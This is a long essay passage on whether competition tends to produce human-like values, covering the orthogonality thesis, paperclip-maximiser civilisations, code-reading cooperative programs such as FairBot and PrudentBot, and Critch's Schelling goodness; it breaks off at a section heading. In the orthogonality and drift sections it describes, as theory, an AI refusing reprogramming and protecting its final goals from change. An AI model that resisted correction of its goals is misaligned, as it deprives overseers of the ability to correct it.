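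The test behind the figure of 961 out of 962 was less demanding than it sounds. Readers were told to count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and it would be odd for an ethnographer to use such phrases for something people despised. The categories are also broad. Reciprocity includes revenge, helping one's group includes going to war for it, and respecting property means not stealing "from your group at least". So the survey shows that humans widely approve of cooperating with their own people, but not that they widely approve of kindness to everyone.

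The larger problem is that the survey covered only approval of cooperation, not what else people moralise. The psychologist Paul Bloom raised this in a comment published with the paper. He suggests that people everywhere care what happens to a corpse and have strong views about sex that have little to do with whether anyone is a good cooperator. He adds that rats and dogs cooperate, presumably without any notion of right and wrong, so the need to cooperate cannot by itself explain why morality exists. If he is right, an agent can be disposed to cooperate without having moral values.

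Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban argue in another comment that some norms make cooperation worse. People support bans on selling kidneys partly because they consider the body sacred, but these bans prevent exchanges that would benefit both sides. Other norms benefit whoever invokes them. In one experiment, a player who had done three times as much work as another thought it fairer to split the earnings in proportion to work, while the other player thought an equal split was fairer. The philosopher David Wong adds that morality also contains ideals of a worthwhile life. Confucians, for example, admire a well-performed ritual partly for the respect it expresses and partly for its beauty.

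Curry and colleagues reply that many of these cases do concern cooperation. For example, people condemn a punch in an unprovoked attack but not in self-defence, and an unburied corpse endangers everyone's health. The first example is persuasive, but the second is less so. A family that insists on bringing a body home from a distant war is not thinking about infection, and a theory that can find a cooperative purpose for any custom is hard to refute. Curry and colleagues accept that sexual morality is still poorly understood.

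Even if their theory were entirely correct, it would explain only morality, which is one part of what humans value. Millidge's list of values leaves out beauty. It includes play and curiosity, which he plausibly explains as drives to explore that keep a learner from settling into whatever it already does well. But a learner living alone would need to explore just as much, so cooperation is not the reason play is on the list.

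He also insists that none of our cooperative values comes from slack, meaning spare resources that let creatures drift away from what competition rewards. In his view, such drift mostly produces strange things that nobody really values. By contrast, the economist Robin Hanson proposes in *the past and future of good and evil* that weak cultural selection has recently let people drift back towards foragers' habits and attitudes, and that wealth, health and peace have made them unusually willing to indulge forager-style moral preferences. If Hanson is even partly right, some values that modern people hold dear have flourished because competition was weak, and stronger competition might remove them.

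### Would other societies store similar norms?

Millidge supports the last premise with two observations about animals. Pet owners can see something like affection in their animals, and cooperation has evolved independently many times. Both observations are fair, but they support each other less than they seem to. Dogs resemble us partly because we share ancestors that already raised and fed their young, so dogs are not an independent test of what cooperation leads to. Ants are much closer to an independent test, and their large societies work by inherited colony cues and, as far as anyone can tell, without affection.

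One commenter on Millidge's talk thinks that evolution could have found several sets of drives that would lead tool-using, sociable omnivores to reproduce. Omnivores with different drives might have social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's, though both legs fit a coarse description such as "a thing for walking". Another commenter makes a similar point about affection. At its simplest, affection might be an association between certain companions and food. In humans and some other animals, it also involves seeking out a friend's company, feeling better in it, and wanting to further the friend's interests. The simple association could easily recur among very different cooperators. It is much less clear whether the other features would recur, and they are what people mean when they hope that affection will survive.

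A trait can also be useful without being the best available means. The comment about habits compares Millidge's reasoning with a mistake that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky attributed to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber had suggested that an AI driven to compress its sensory data would take up science and art, since both reveal patterns. But such an AI could do far better by arranging to receive encrypted streams of zeros and then the key, which would let it compress a vast amount of apparent noise to almost nothing. Similarly, friendship helps agents cooperate better than they would with no bonds at all, but an agent that can copy itself may do better still by working with its copies. Humans never had that option, so we can learn little from their evolution about whether friendship would win against it.

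Simulations could help here, but agents built on language models are a poor choice. Millidge points out that such models understand human values very well, because the text they learned from is full of those values. If a group of them began keeping promises and shaming cheats, they might only be reproducing patterns from that text. A better test would use agents that learn only from the results of their own actions. Programmers would still have to decide which games the agents play, whether they can punish each other and how much they can see. Human-like norms would be strong evidence of convergence if they appeared under many different choices, but much weaker evidence if they depended on a few.

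### What perfect coordination would remove

Millidge gives several reasons to expect AI systems to cooperate far better than humans. They could send each other their internal states instead of compressing their thoughts into words. They could remember a wrong that a human would have forgotten after 60 years, and they could read each other's code to check for deception. But he explains human values as responses to poor memory, hidden intentions and the constant temptation to cheat. If AI systems overcome all of these, they also remove the pressures that, on his account, produce and maintain those values.

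Many species of cave fish that live in permanent darkness have lost their sight, because mutations that damage the eyes do no harm where eyes are useless. Similarly, anger at cheats would be useless where nobody can cheat. Millidge accepts this and says that if monitoring were perfect, many human values would "kind of disappear, although maybe this is good".

It may well be good to lose envy and suspicion. But his argument explains affection in the same way as anger, as something that helps agents cooperate when they might let each other down. It therefore gives no reason to think that perfect coordination would remove the unpleasant values and keep the pleasant ones.

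One possible reply is that coordination will never be perfect. Millidge notes that light takes minutes to cross a mind built around a star and years to reach the next star, so a distant colony could change its aims long before anyone else found out. He also expects any collective mind to face something like cancer, with some parts reproducing for their own benefit. Deterrence would still be necessary in both cases. But a large mind's defences against its own rogue parts might be more like an immune system than a conscience, and that is not what most people mean when they hope human values will last.

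Values might also persist after the conditions that produced them end because those who hold them want to keep them. People who love their friends would not generally take a pill to stop loving them, even if friendship no longer brought any advantage, and a society that felt the same way could deliberately protect its attachments. This seems the more promising possibility, but competition would then play no further part in preserving the values. It also works only for a society that already has them, since one that reached perfect coordination by another route would have no such attachments to protect and no reason to develop them.

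### Cooperation as the default for advanced minds

The case for expecting advanced minds to cooperate is stronger than the case for expecting them to share our values. Millidge argues that even an agent that cares only about reproducing would usually gain from cooperation, and that agents wiser than humans should fight fewer wars that leave everyone worse off. He argues that disloyalty kept ancient Egypt from becoming a world government. A pharaoh had to send out generals who might want his throne and officials who might keep the taxes. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it.

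Game theory supports part of this argument. Long-lived agents with good memories should be more likely than humans to meet again and to remember how they were treated, and better monitoring makes cheating less attractive. These reasons to cooperate don't depend on goodwill, so they apply to an enormous range of possible minds. But as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they work only on agents that others can reward or hurt, and they make cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

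The LessWrong discussion *varieties of doom* suggests another motive that could enter the calculation. The idea is that human minds are made of parts that learned to work together, and that a superintelligence built the same way might tend to see other such minds as something like near kin when it could talk with them. The suggestion is limited to minds that work like ours in this respect, and it comes with the caveat that it guarantees nothing, because humans are not always nice to each other either.

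Several commenters on Millidge's talk accepted that AI systems might cooperate, but asked how that would benefit anyone else. One said that competition had produced goodness among humans of similar power, but that our treatment of other species was not encouraging. Another said that when a wild animal strays into human territory, humans coordinate their response so well that they might as well be a single organism. A third thinks human cooperation depends partly on people following rules even when they would gain by breaking them. This works while humans are the only agents involved, but it leaves them open to exploitation by selfish agents that adapt and copy themselves quickly.

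Another commenter denied that any natural force systematically produces goodness, a view Carlsmith calls "deep atheism". The respondent, apparently Millidge, mostly agreed, saying that competition can produce goodness, and did in human evolution, but does not do so always or systematically. The respondent still thought cooperation may be "a fairly large attractor", meaning an outcome that many starting points lead to. But this cooperation need not include humans or come with values we would consider good.

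## The paperclip civilisation as a counterexample

The paperclip civilisation is the best-known attempt to describe a society that cooperates without having values that humans would call good. Wei Dai's civilisation of agents aligned with each other is a similar example. The paperclip example works only if an agent clever enough to belong to a civilisation can want nothing but paperclips, and if a great many such agents can cooperate.

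### Intelligence without human goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that intelligent agents can have such goals. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is goals, nearly every point on the graph is a possible agent. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

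By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which he distinguishes from being reasonable. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational, but the man could still be very good at planning, for instance by scheduling all his dentist visits for Tuesdays.

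If David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, a paperclip maximiser clever enough to realise that paperclips don't matter would still go on making them. Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume, however. Even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a mind could plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to understand them. The paperclip maximiser may then lack something important, but this doesn't weaken the counterexample, which is meant to show that a society could cooperate without it.

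Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article on the theory of AI, distinguishes two forms of the thesis. The weak form holds that at least one possible agent design pursues paperclips. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient, and that building it involves no difficulty beyond the difficulty of making paperclips.

The article supports both by imagining that aliens offer us a fortune for every paperclip. We would have no special trouble working out what to do. We would look for metal, study whatever science helped, and keep ourselves fed. Which plan yields the most paperclips is a factual question, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could answer it as well as we could. It would also have a reason to keep its goal. Reprogramming itself to care about people would lead to fewer paperclips, so it would choose not to, much as Gandhi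 would refuse a pill that made him want to kill.

Neither form of the thesis implies that such agents are common. Jessica Taylor, who has written a critique of the thesis, points out that "could in principle" is compatible with some combinations of intelligence and goals being much more natural and likely than others. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises people for defending the modest claim about possibility and then treating it as showing that intelligence and motives are almost unrelated in practice. The paperclip counterexample needs only the weak form, because one possible society is enough to refute the necessity reading.

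### Why its members cooperate

Suppose the payoffs in the standard prisoner's dilemma are paperclips. An agent that wanted only to own paperclips would defect, but a paperclip maximiser doesn't care who makes or owns them, so it adds the two payoffs together.

| Total paperclips | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Defect | 5 + 0 = 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

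Cooperating yields 6 instead of 5 if the other player cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if the other player defects, so it is the better choice even in a single round between strangers. Because both players rank the outcomes identically, the dilemma has become a common-payoff game.

This cooperation does not weaken as the society grows. In the public goods game described earlier, every coin in the common fund turns into three, so a paperclip maximiser would contribute as readily with a million players as with two. Nobody would need to watch for free-riders or be persuaded to punish them. A member would let itself be melted down if its metal would make more paperclips than its future work.

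Coordination could still fail. Two members might travel to the same iron deposit and leave another untouched, so they would need messages, maps and conventions about who goes where. Members would rarely have a reason to lie to each other. A member who was sure that a neighbour had misjudged how much iron a mine held might be tempted to deceive that neighbour so that more paperclips got made. But it would usually do better to share its evidence, since it might be the one who was wrong.

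Agents can cooperate without caring about each other's payoffs as much as their own. Suppose an agent values each unit of the other's payoff at *a* units of its own. If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*a* and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better when *a* is more than 2/3. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 5*a* and defecting is worth 1 + *a*, so cooperating is better when *a* is more than 1/4. An agent therefore cooperates whatever the other does if *a* is more than 2/3. If *a* is between 1/4 and 2/3, it would rather be exploited than have both sides defect, but it would still exploit a cooperator.

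A selfish agent has an a of 0. A paperclip maximiser dealing with another paperclip maximiser has an a of 1, as does a saint who cares about a stranger exactly as much as about herself. Because the calculation is the same for the maximiser and the saint, an observer can't tell them apart by their cooperation alone.

### When the goals differ

Agents with different final goals may give no weight to each other's payoffs. Yudkowsky's essay *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* describes such a case. He thinks the usual story about two prisoners is misleading, because humans who are told to pretend to be selfish still feel some sympathy for the other prisoner.

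In his version, four billion people have a fatal disease that only one substance can cure. Humans can produce the substance only by working with a paperclip maximiser from another dimension, which wants it for paperclips. The two sides have never met before and will never meet again. Each can either cooperate or seize more of the substance for itself, but seizing it destroys some of it.

| | Paperclip maximiser cooperates | Paperclip maximiser defects |
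|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

If the paperclip maximiser cooperates, humans who cooperate in return give up a billion lives for two paperclips. Yudkowsky also stipulates that the machine feels neither pleasure nor pain, so betraying it would not hurt it. Human values create the temptation to defect here, because the more people care about the sick, the more they want to seize the substance. Yet if both sides defect, they save one billion lives and make one paperclip, when cooperation would have saved two billion lives and made two paperclips.

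They meet only once, so repetition can't help. But Yudkowsky thinks two rational agents can sometimes cooperate anyway, if each will cooperate only when it expects the other to do the same. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) shows how computer programs could do this when each can read the other's code before they play.

The simplest such program, called CliqueBot, cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It can never be exploited, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy's code would make the other defect. A more flexible program might run its opponent's code to see what it does, but if the opponent does the same, they will simulate each other forever.

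Barasz and colleagues instead study FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove mathematically that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose a formal system can prove that *if* a certain statement has a proof, then the statement is true. The theorem says that the system can then prove the statement itself.

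If the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" has a proof, then FairBot will find that its opponent cooperates, and so will cooperate, which makes the statement true. This is the condition in Löb's theorem, so the statement does have a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate. A similar argument works for two FairBots written in different programming languages.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats this derivation in arguing that neither player could gain by switching to another program. FairBot doesn't cooperate with a program that defects against it, so with the standard payoffs its opponent can never get 5 and can get at most the 3 from mutual cooperation.

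FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could exploit that program by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, so they designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

| | An exact copy | A copy written differently | A program that always cooperates | A program that always defects |
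|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

The PrudentBot paper uses a deliberately silly example to defend defecting against a program that always cooperates. Someone with a cold could "repay" the virus for not making her sicker by infecting her friends, but nobody feels obliged to. If she cared about viruses roughly as much as about her friends, the payoffs would change and she would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. PrudentBot cooperates only if the other side can make its own choice conditional, so it won't cooperate with an agent that is merely kind.

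These programs cooperate without affection, reputation or any prospect of meeting again, so they are a more interesting counterexample than agents with identical goals. They are also far from practical, because they need a perfectly reliable exchange of code and possibly enormous amounts of computation. Humans read each other's minds far less well than these programs read each other's code. Barasz and colleagues say their results do not show that intelligent agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma.

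### Merging

Two agents could even replace themselves with a single agent that serves both their goals. Millidge mentions this possibility and thinks it would undermine the usual assumptions of economics, under which the agents in a market are fixed.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a stapler maximiser are competing for 100 units of resources, each enough to make one paperclip or one stapler. The paperclip maximiser would have a 99% chance of winning a war, but the war would destroy 20 units. Its expected gain from fighting is 0.99 × 80 = 79.2 units, and the stapler maximiser's is 0.01 × 80 = 0.8.

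| | Paperclips | Staplers |
|---|---|---|
| War (expected) | 79.2 | 0.8 |
| Split the resources 99 to 1 | 99 | 1 |
| Maximise a weighted sum, with weights 0.99 and 0.01 | 100 | 0 |
| Lottery for all the resources, at odds of 99 to 1 (expected) | 99 | 1 |

Dividing the resources 99 to 1 is better than war for both sides. The most obvious design for a merged agent, which maximises 0.99 times the number of paperclips plus 0.01 times the number of staplers, would not produce this split. Each unit of resources would add 0.99 to the total as a paperclip and only 0.01 as a stapler, so the agent would make 100 paperclips and no staplers. Even a weight of 0.49 would get the stapler side nothing, so it would rather fight for the 0.8 staplers it could expect from a war.

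The problem is that both goals are linear, meaning that the hundredth paperclip is worth as much as the first. Most human desires weaken as they are met. Someone with plenty of food would give up some of it for company, so a compromise between such desires usually leaves room for both. The two machines, by contrast, would have to write the division of resources into the merged agent, or hold a lottery and build a successor that pursues only the winner's goal.

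They would also have to agree on the terms. Any deal that gives the stapler side between 0.8 and 20.8 units beats war for both, which leaves 20 units to bargain over. Barasz and colleagues do not solve this bargaining problem, and they expect it to be harder still when three agents must divide a prize. The two sides could also disagree about the odds. If the stapler side believed it had a 30% chance of winning, it would expect 24 units from war. The paperclip side would still expect 79.2, and no division of 100 units can satisfy both because their expectations add up to 103.2. Agents that could inspect each other's weapons and calculations would find it easier to agree on the odds than two human governments would.

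### Devils and bees

Philosophers distinguished cooperation from goodness long before anyone thought of paperclip maximisers. Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that even a nation of devils could set up a working state if they were intelligent. Each devil wants the others to obey the law but secretly wants to exempt itself. A good constitution sets their selfish aims against each other, so that in public they behave as though they had no bad intentions.

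Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (1871), imagined people raised under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees. He had little doubt that unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, as worker bees do, and that mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. He still expected such creatures to have a conscience.

Kant's devils obey laws that humans would recognise, but for selfish reasons, which counts against the view that a large society needs good motives. Darwin's bee-like people sincerely feel a duty to do things that humans consider monstrous, so they count against the view that such a society needs familiar rules. The paperclip civilisation is a more extreme case than either, because it lacks both human motives and most human rules.

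The paperclip civilisation is also less realistic than Darwin's hive-bee example. Evolution did produce hive-bees, and a species that bred as they do might conceivably have become intelligent. Millidge assumes that other cooperating societies would face the same problems as ours, but Darwin's example suggests that those problems depend on how a species breeds. This makes it evidence about what evolution tends to produce, as well as about what is possible.

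### Is it only one agent?

If all the members want exactly the same thing, perhaps the paperclip civilisation is a single agent with many bodies, and its cooperation is no more impressive than that of a person's two hands. Bostrom gives this objection some support. He suggests that for some purposes it would be better to count software agents by their final goals than by their bodies, since they could copy themselves, swap memories and rewrite their own personalities. The paperclip civilisation would then count as one agent.

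But a shared goal isn't enough to make many agents one. Saints who cared equally about everyone would also rank outcomes identically, and they would still be separate people. The paperclip makers could likewise live in different places, know different things and make their own decisions. Each could also defect, and would if that led to more paperclips.

Someone who remains unconvinced can use agents with different goals instead. A paperclip maximiser and a stapler maximiser that cooperate because they have read each other's code are clearly two agents, and neither has any human values. The counterexample is most secure when they make deals and remain separate, because if they merge, the objection returns that a single agent has nobody to cooperate with.

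### Errors, distance and drift

A real society would not stay perfectly unanimous. Suppose copying an agent accidentally changed its goal one time in a million. A civilisation that made a trillion copies would contain about a million members who wanted something else. After a million generations of copying, only 37% of lineages would still have the original goal. Agents with altered goals would have a reason to hide, steal and recruit, so the civilisation would seem to need norms.

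Its members would certainly want to prevent this. Bostrom argues that almost any agent has an instrumental reason to protect its final goals from change, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Much of the protection could be ordinary engineering. If the civilisation made every copy twice, independently, and destroyed any pair that did not match, an error would get through only if both copies went wrong in the same way. With the same error rate, that would happen at most once in a trillion pairs. (A flaw in the copying machine itself could spoil both copies at once, so the check would not be perfect.)

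A colony several light years away can't ask for instructions each time it finds a new asteroid, so it would need standing rules about which metal belongs to which colony. Because members can misjudge the facts, they might also make more paperclips by following such rules even when breaking them seems better, just as the thief in the earlier example did better never to steal. The objection is right that a paperclip civilisation would need inspections, honest records and limits on individual judgement. But none of this requires indignation or a sense of justice, and a member whose goal had changed would probably be melted down without a fair trial.

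Dealings with outsiders could bring the paperclip civilisation closer to human values. Bostrom points out that an agent may miss good deals if its partners don't trust it to keep its side. It might therefore have a reason to make keeping its commitments a final goal, and to let others verify that it had done so. A paperclip maximiser could make this change to get more paperclips, but afterwards it would keep its word even when that meant fewer of them. This supports the view that cooperation tends to produce some human-like values, though the maximiser would have no similar reason to start valuing music.

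### Could it arise through competition?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that a paperclip maximiser is possible but doubts that one would win a long competition. The maximiser would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed. It would also have to resist any change to its goals that would make it a better competitor. Rivals that valued intelligence and flexibility for their own sake would have neither burden. The essay compares this with human history, in which an urge to explore the next valley grew into an effort to map the radiation left over from the early universe.

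Translation is probably only a small burden. A civilisation that can take apart planets should be able to keep track of paperclips, which are much easier to define than "intelligence". Arbital also notes that a paperclip maximiser can study science and gather resources while they are useful, without valuing them for their own sake.

The essay's argument is more persuasive about how a civilisation uses its resources. Suppose two civilisations could each double in size every year by reinvesting everything, but one uses a tenth of its resources each year to make paperclips. After 20 years, the paperclip makers will be only about 12% as large as their rival. They could postpone the paperclips until they had won, but if the competition never ended, they would never make any.

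Human values face the same problem. A society that spent a tenth of its resources on concerts and parks would fall behind just as fast, unless these made it more productive. Human values can survive such competition only to the extent that they help a society compete, as Millidge thinks friendship does. The essay predicts that the eventual winners will pursue neither paperclips nor human morality, but ever greater intelligence. If that is right, the paperclip civilisation is unlikely, but the society that beats it is also a counterexample. One reader doubted that intelligence would win, and suggested that huge numbers of simple agents might prevail by copying themselves quickly, as ants have done successfully.

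*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* is more hopeful. It argues that complex systems tend towards cooperation and treats the paperclip maximiser as a rare case of defection. It also predicts that advanced AI systems descended from language models will have human values built deep into them. The word "defector" fits a lone machine that attacks everyone else, but not a civilisation whose members never defect against each other.

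Cooperation can serve ends that its founders would have rejected. The Praetorian Guard existed to protect the Roman emperors, but its members conspired to kill several of them. But the guards had human values, so their example is little evidence of which other values would survive centuries of competition.

The objection from competition therefore does not save the necessity reading, because an unlikely society is still possible, but it does protect the tendency reading from this counterexample. Bostrom thinks that an intelligent social species that had evolved elsewhere might well show loyalty to its group, resent free-riders and care about its reputation, and denies only that an artificial mind would need to.

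### The rules that would remain

A paperclip civilisation would have some rules even if all its members agreed on everything, so it may seem to confirm the modest claim that every large cooperating society has cooperative norms. To test this, we can check how many of the seven kinds of behaviour that Curry and colleagues looked for in 60 societies would remain in it.

| Behaviour | In the paperclip civilisation |
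|---|---|
| Helping family | Pointless, since a relative's paperclips count no more than a stranger's |
| Helping one's group | Constant, as a means to paperclips |
| Reciprocating | Unnecessary, since members help whether or not anyone has helped them |
| Being brave | Members take any risk that raises the expected number of paperclips |
| Respecting superiors | Members follow whoever has the best information |
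| Dividing disputed resources | Members have no disputes over shares, and the metal goes to the most efficient factory |
| Respecting property | Members keep to their own mines because it avoids confusion |

The paperclip civilisation behaves in some ways like a human society, but it lacks most of the human reasons for doing so. Humans need a rule against stealing because people are tempted to steal. In the paperclip civilisation, a rule about who uses which mine is more like a rule about which side of the road to drive on, since nobody gains by breaking it. One could still call it a cooperative norm, but then the modest claim would be very weak, because even a timetable would count as such a norm.

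The claim is more substantive for agents with different goals. A paperclip maximiser and a stapler maximiser that divide their resources do have an incentive to cheat, so they need a rule against breaking agreements and a way to ensure that both follow it. This gives them a reason to adopt at least one norm that humans would recognise as moral. The norm covers only those who can make agreements and whose cooperation is worth having, so it would protect a human only while she had something to offer.

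## Norms that every large cooperating society might recognise

A paperclip maximiser and a stapler maximiser may be able to share other norms besides a rule against breaking agreements. Critch argues in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* that very different civilisations could independently work out that certain moral answers are the obvious ones to give. This may be true even if those civilisations would not share human values.

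### Trying to give the same answer

Critch considers moral questions that allow only two answers, "good" and "bad". He doesn't define either word, noting only that calling an act good tends to encourage it more than calling it bad does. He treats both answers as holding all else equal, or *pro tanto*. "Lying is bad" then means that lying counts against a plan. Someone who would lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding can still agree that lying is bad, because the victim's life outweighs the lie.

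He then builds new questions out of an ordinary one. Let Q be the question and P a population.

| Question | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Q | Is stealing good or bad? |
| Plurality version of Q | Which answer would members of P give most often, if each answered Q separately? |
| Schelling version, S(P,Q) | Which answer would they give most often, if each answered separately and all were trying to give P's most common answer? |
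| Cosmic version, C(Q) | What is the answer to S(G,Q), where G includes every plausible kind of intelligent civilisation? |

In the Schelling version, the shared aim is also common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of it, everyone knows that everyone knows of it, and so on. An act is Schelling-good for a population if the answer to S(P,Q) is "good". Critch stresses that this describes how the members would answer and doesn't make the act good.

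Someone who is asked "Is Asia big?" may wonder what to compare it with. If she only has to match everyone else's answer, she will say yes at once.

When people want their answers to match, a small majority can become near unanimity. Suppose 55% of a population leans towards "bad" and 45% towards "good". If everyone reported their own leaning, two members picked at random would agree only about half the time. But if each member imagines how a fair sample of 101 others lean and goes with the majority, about 84% of the population will answer "bad". If members anticipate this and repeat the same reasoning, almost everyone will answer "bad".

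People are also more likely to participate when they are confident about what others will do. In the Paris example, crossing the city takes time, so someone who can't guess where the others will go may not go at all. If she expects most of them at the Eiffel Tower, she is more likely to set off, which gives the others more reason to go too. Critch calls this the Schelling participation effect. Something has to start it, such as a landmark that already stands out.

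### Strangers from other civilisations

The members of G know only that each of them belongs to a civilisation that has survived and grown. They share no landmark like the Eiffel Tower, so an obvious answer must rest on facts that almost any such civilisation would have noticed. Critch suggests the value of accurate information, the harm caused by conflict and the benefits of reliable cooperation.

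He looks in particular for scale-invariant norms, which help individuals within a group, groups within a society, and societies dealing with one another. A rule against burning down other people's food stores, for example, is as useful between countries as between neighbours. Civilisations with such norms should tend to grow larger, and a larger civilisation contributes more answers.

The survey is imaginary. Critch does not claim that aliens are trying to agree with us, or that any particular alien civilisation exists. He compares this reasoning to that of someone walking along a cliff above the sea, who can conclude, without starting to swim, that she would probably drown if she fell.

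### The argument about stealing

Critch defines stealing as crossing the resource boundaries of an agent (or part of a system) that is capable of mutual coordination, without permission. The act must also predictably upset expectations about who controls what. Stable predation, such as lions hunting gazelles, doesn't count because the gazelles presumably never expected to be left alone.

His argument that "stealing is bad" is the answer to the cosmic version has five steps:

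1. The case for norms against stealing is easy to make. Anything with plans, resources and boundaries needs some of them to stay stable, and stealing disrupts them. Most civilisations, weighted by population, would therefore develop some norm against it.
2. The case for "stealing is good" is hard to make. In a society that openly encouraged theft, everyone would have to guard everything from everyone else, and long-term plans would rarely succeed.
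3. This difference is easy to notice. The argument against stealing is short and general, while arguments for it need increasingly contrived assumptions.
4. Noticing the difference drives convergence. Each respondent expects the others to notice it too, so "bad" becomes the obvious answer for anyone trying to match them.
5. "Stealing is bad" is therefore the answer that diverse civilisations would most often give.

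The argument does not assume private property. Even a commune that owns everything jointly needs to know who has the tractor and when. Critch also compares societies to a simple cell, whose chemical pathways must not disrupt each other too much, and to computer programs, which can crash if they interfere with each other's memory.

The example of the cell also shows a gap in step 1. A cell keeps its pathways apart by chemistry, without norms, and a society with perfect locks could likewise have stable boundaries without anyone disapproving of theft. But its members could still understand why societies with worse locks would disapprove of theft, and the later steps require only that understanding.

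### The argument about trade

Critch argues in the same way for mutually beneficial trade, which he defines as an exchange of resources that helps each side survive, grow or reproduce. Resources rarely start out where they are most useful, so some exchange nearly always helps. A society whose parts flourish will usually flourish too, while one that discouraged all such exchanges would struggle to grow. This difference between the two societies is also easy to notice, so "good" becomes the obvious answer to whether such trade is good or bad.

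Trade can benefit both parties and harm others, as when a factory and its customers gain from a process that poisons a river. Critch accepts this and says his verdict on trade holds only when all else is equal. His definition of trade is also narrower than the usual one, because a norm that every civilisation can see the point of has to leave out pleasures that only some of them have. If two musicians swap songs and both are delighted, the swap doesn't count as trade unless the songs help them survive, grow or reproduce.

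Critch expects questions closer to human life to be harder. He speculates that civilisations would also converge on the view that punishing a man for a loving sexual relationship with another man is bad. But he thinks any argument for this must be more complex than the one about stealing, because it involves love, sex and maleness, and other species may lack some of these.

### Recognising, endorsing and following a norm

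Critch says that people recognise a norm when they work out that it is the Schelling answer, endorse it when they tell others that it is good, and follow it when they let it guide their behaviour at least somewhat. Critch describes communities where everyone trying to match each other's survey answers would have said that premarital sex is bad, although most people were having it.

He calls any statement of this kind a "norm", however few people follow it. His example is that it's good to eat three grams of uranium with applesauce on Tuesdays at 3:05pm. A norm followed by only 1% of the population could even be the cosmic answer, if the other 99% had no norm on the matter and it was easy to see that the norm was more useful than its opposite. So if the argument about stealing succeeds, it shows how civilisations would answer a question, but not how many of them steal.

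Respondents can also fail to recognise the answer. Critch imagines a population with these opinions about some act:

| Share of the population | Opinion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Good | Simple |
| 20% | Bad | Simple |
| 70% | Good | Complex |

Four in five members think the act is good. But a respondent who understands only the simple reasons can explain twice as many "bad" opinions as "good" ones, so she will probably answer "bad". Critch thinks the answer may still be "good" if successful civilisations are better at understanding complex reasons.

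The result depends on what the 70% expect of each other. If they know they are the majority, they will answer "good". If each thinks hardly anyone else has understood the complex reason, they will answer "bad" to match the rest. The whole population would then converge on a verdict that 80% of it rejects.

A long argument that only advanced civilisations could follow might defeat the short argument against stealing. Critch admits that he hasn't ruled this out. He also points out that an exact tie between civilisations' answers is very unlikely, so nearly every question of this kind has an answer. But "bad" would be the answer even if only 50.1% of civilisations gave it, so a question can have an answer without broad agreement.

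### Stealing from insiders and outsiders

One commenter on Critch's essay objects that many societies would find the question about stealing unnatural because it combines two questions. A society of raiders would agree that stealing from insiders is bad but say that stealing from outsiders is good.

Critch replies that the raiders already accept the norm wherever they coordinate with each other, but apply it too narrowly. He treats theft between groups as ordinary theft on a larger scale, because the groups belong to a larger system that can gain from trade or destroy itself by fighting. The raiders could understand this and give "bad" as the expected answer, even if they kept raiding. He concedes that if the question were which of the two is better, the cosmic answer might be stealing from outsiders.

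Societies may come to see the advantage of cooperating with outsiders. In *How does The Circle grow, exactly?*, a character called Bob comes to believe that people shouldn't steal from outsiders either, because trade is worth much more than stolen cattle. His friend Alice instead decides that people shouldn't mislead insiders with cherry-picked statistics. A society could keep making progress like Alice's, treating its own members ever better, without reaching Bob's conclusion.

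Trading with another tribe is better than raiding it only under certain conditions. Suppose a raid brings in cattle worth 10 but ends all dealings with the other tribe, while trade is worth 4 a year. If the tribes have a probability d each year of dealing with each other again the next, trade is worth 4/(1−d) in total, which is at least 10 when d is 0.6 or more. A tribe that is about to move away does better to raid, as does one whose neighbours have nothing to sell and can't fight back.

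The commenter also notes that laws are harder to enforce at larger scales, so tribes and nations may find it harder than individuals to stop fighting. Competition between groups has less effect at larger scales, where there are fewer groups, as with the largest ant supercolony. A norm against theft between civilisations might spread slowly even if it helped them all.

### A civilisation with no use for the idea

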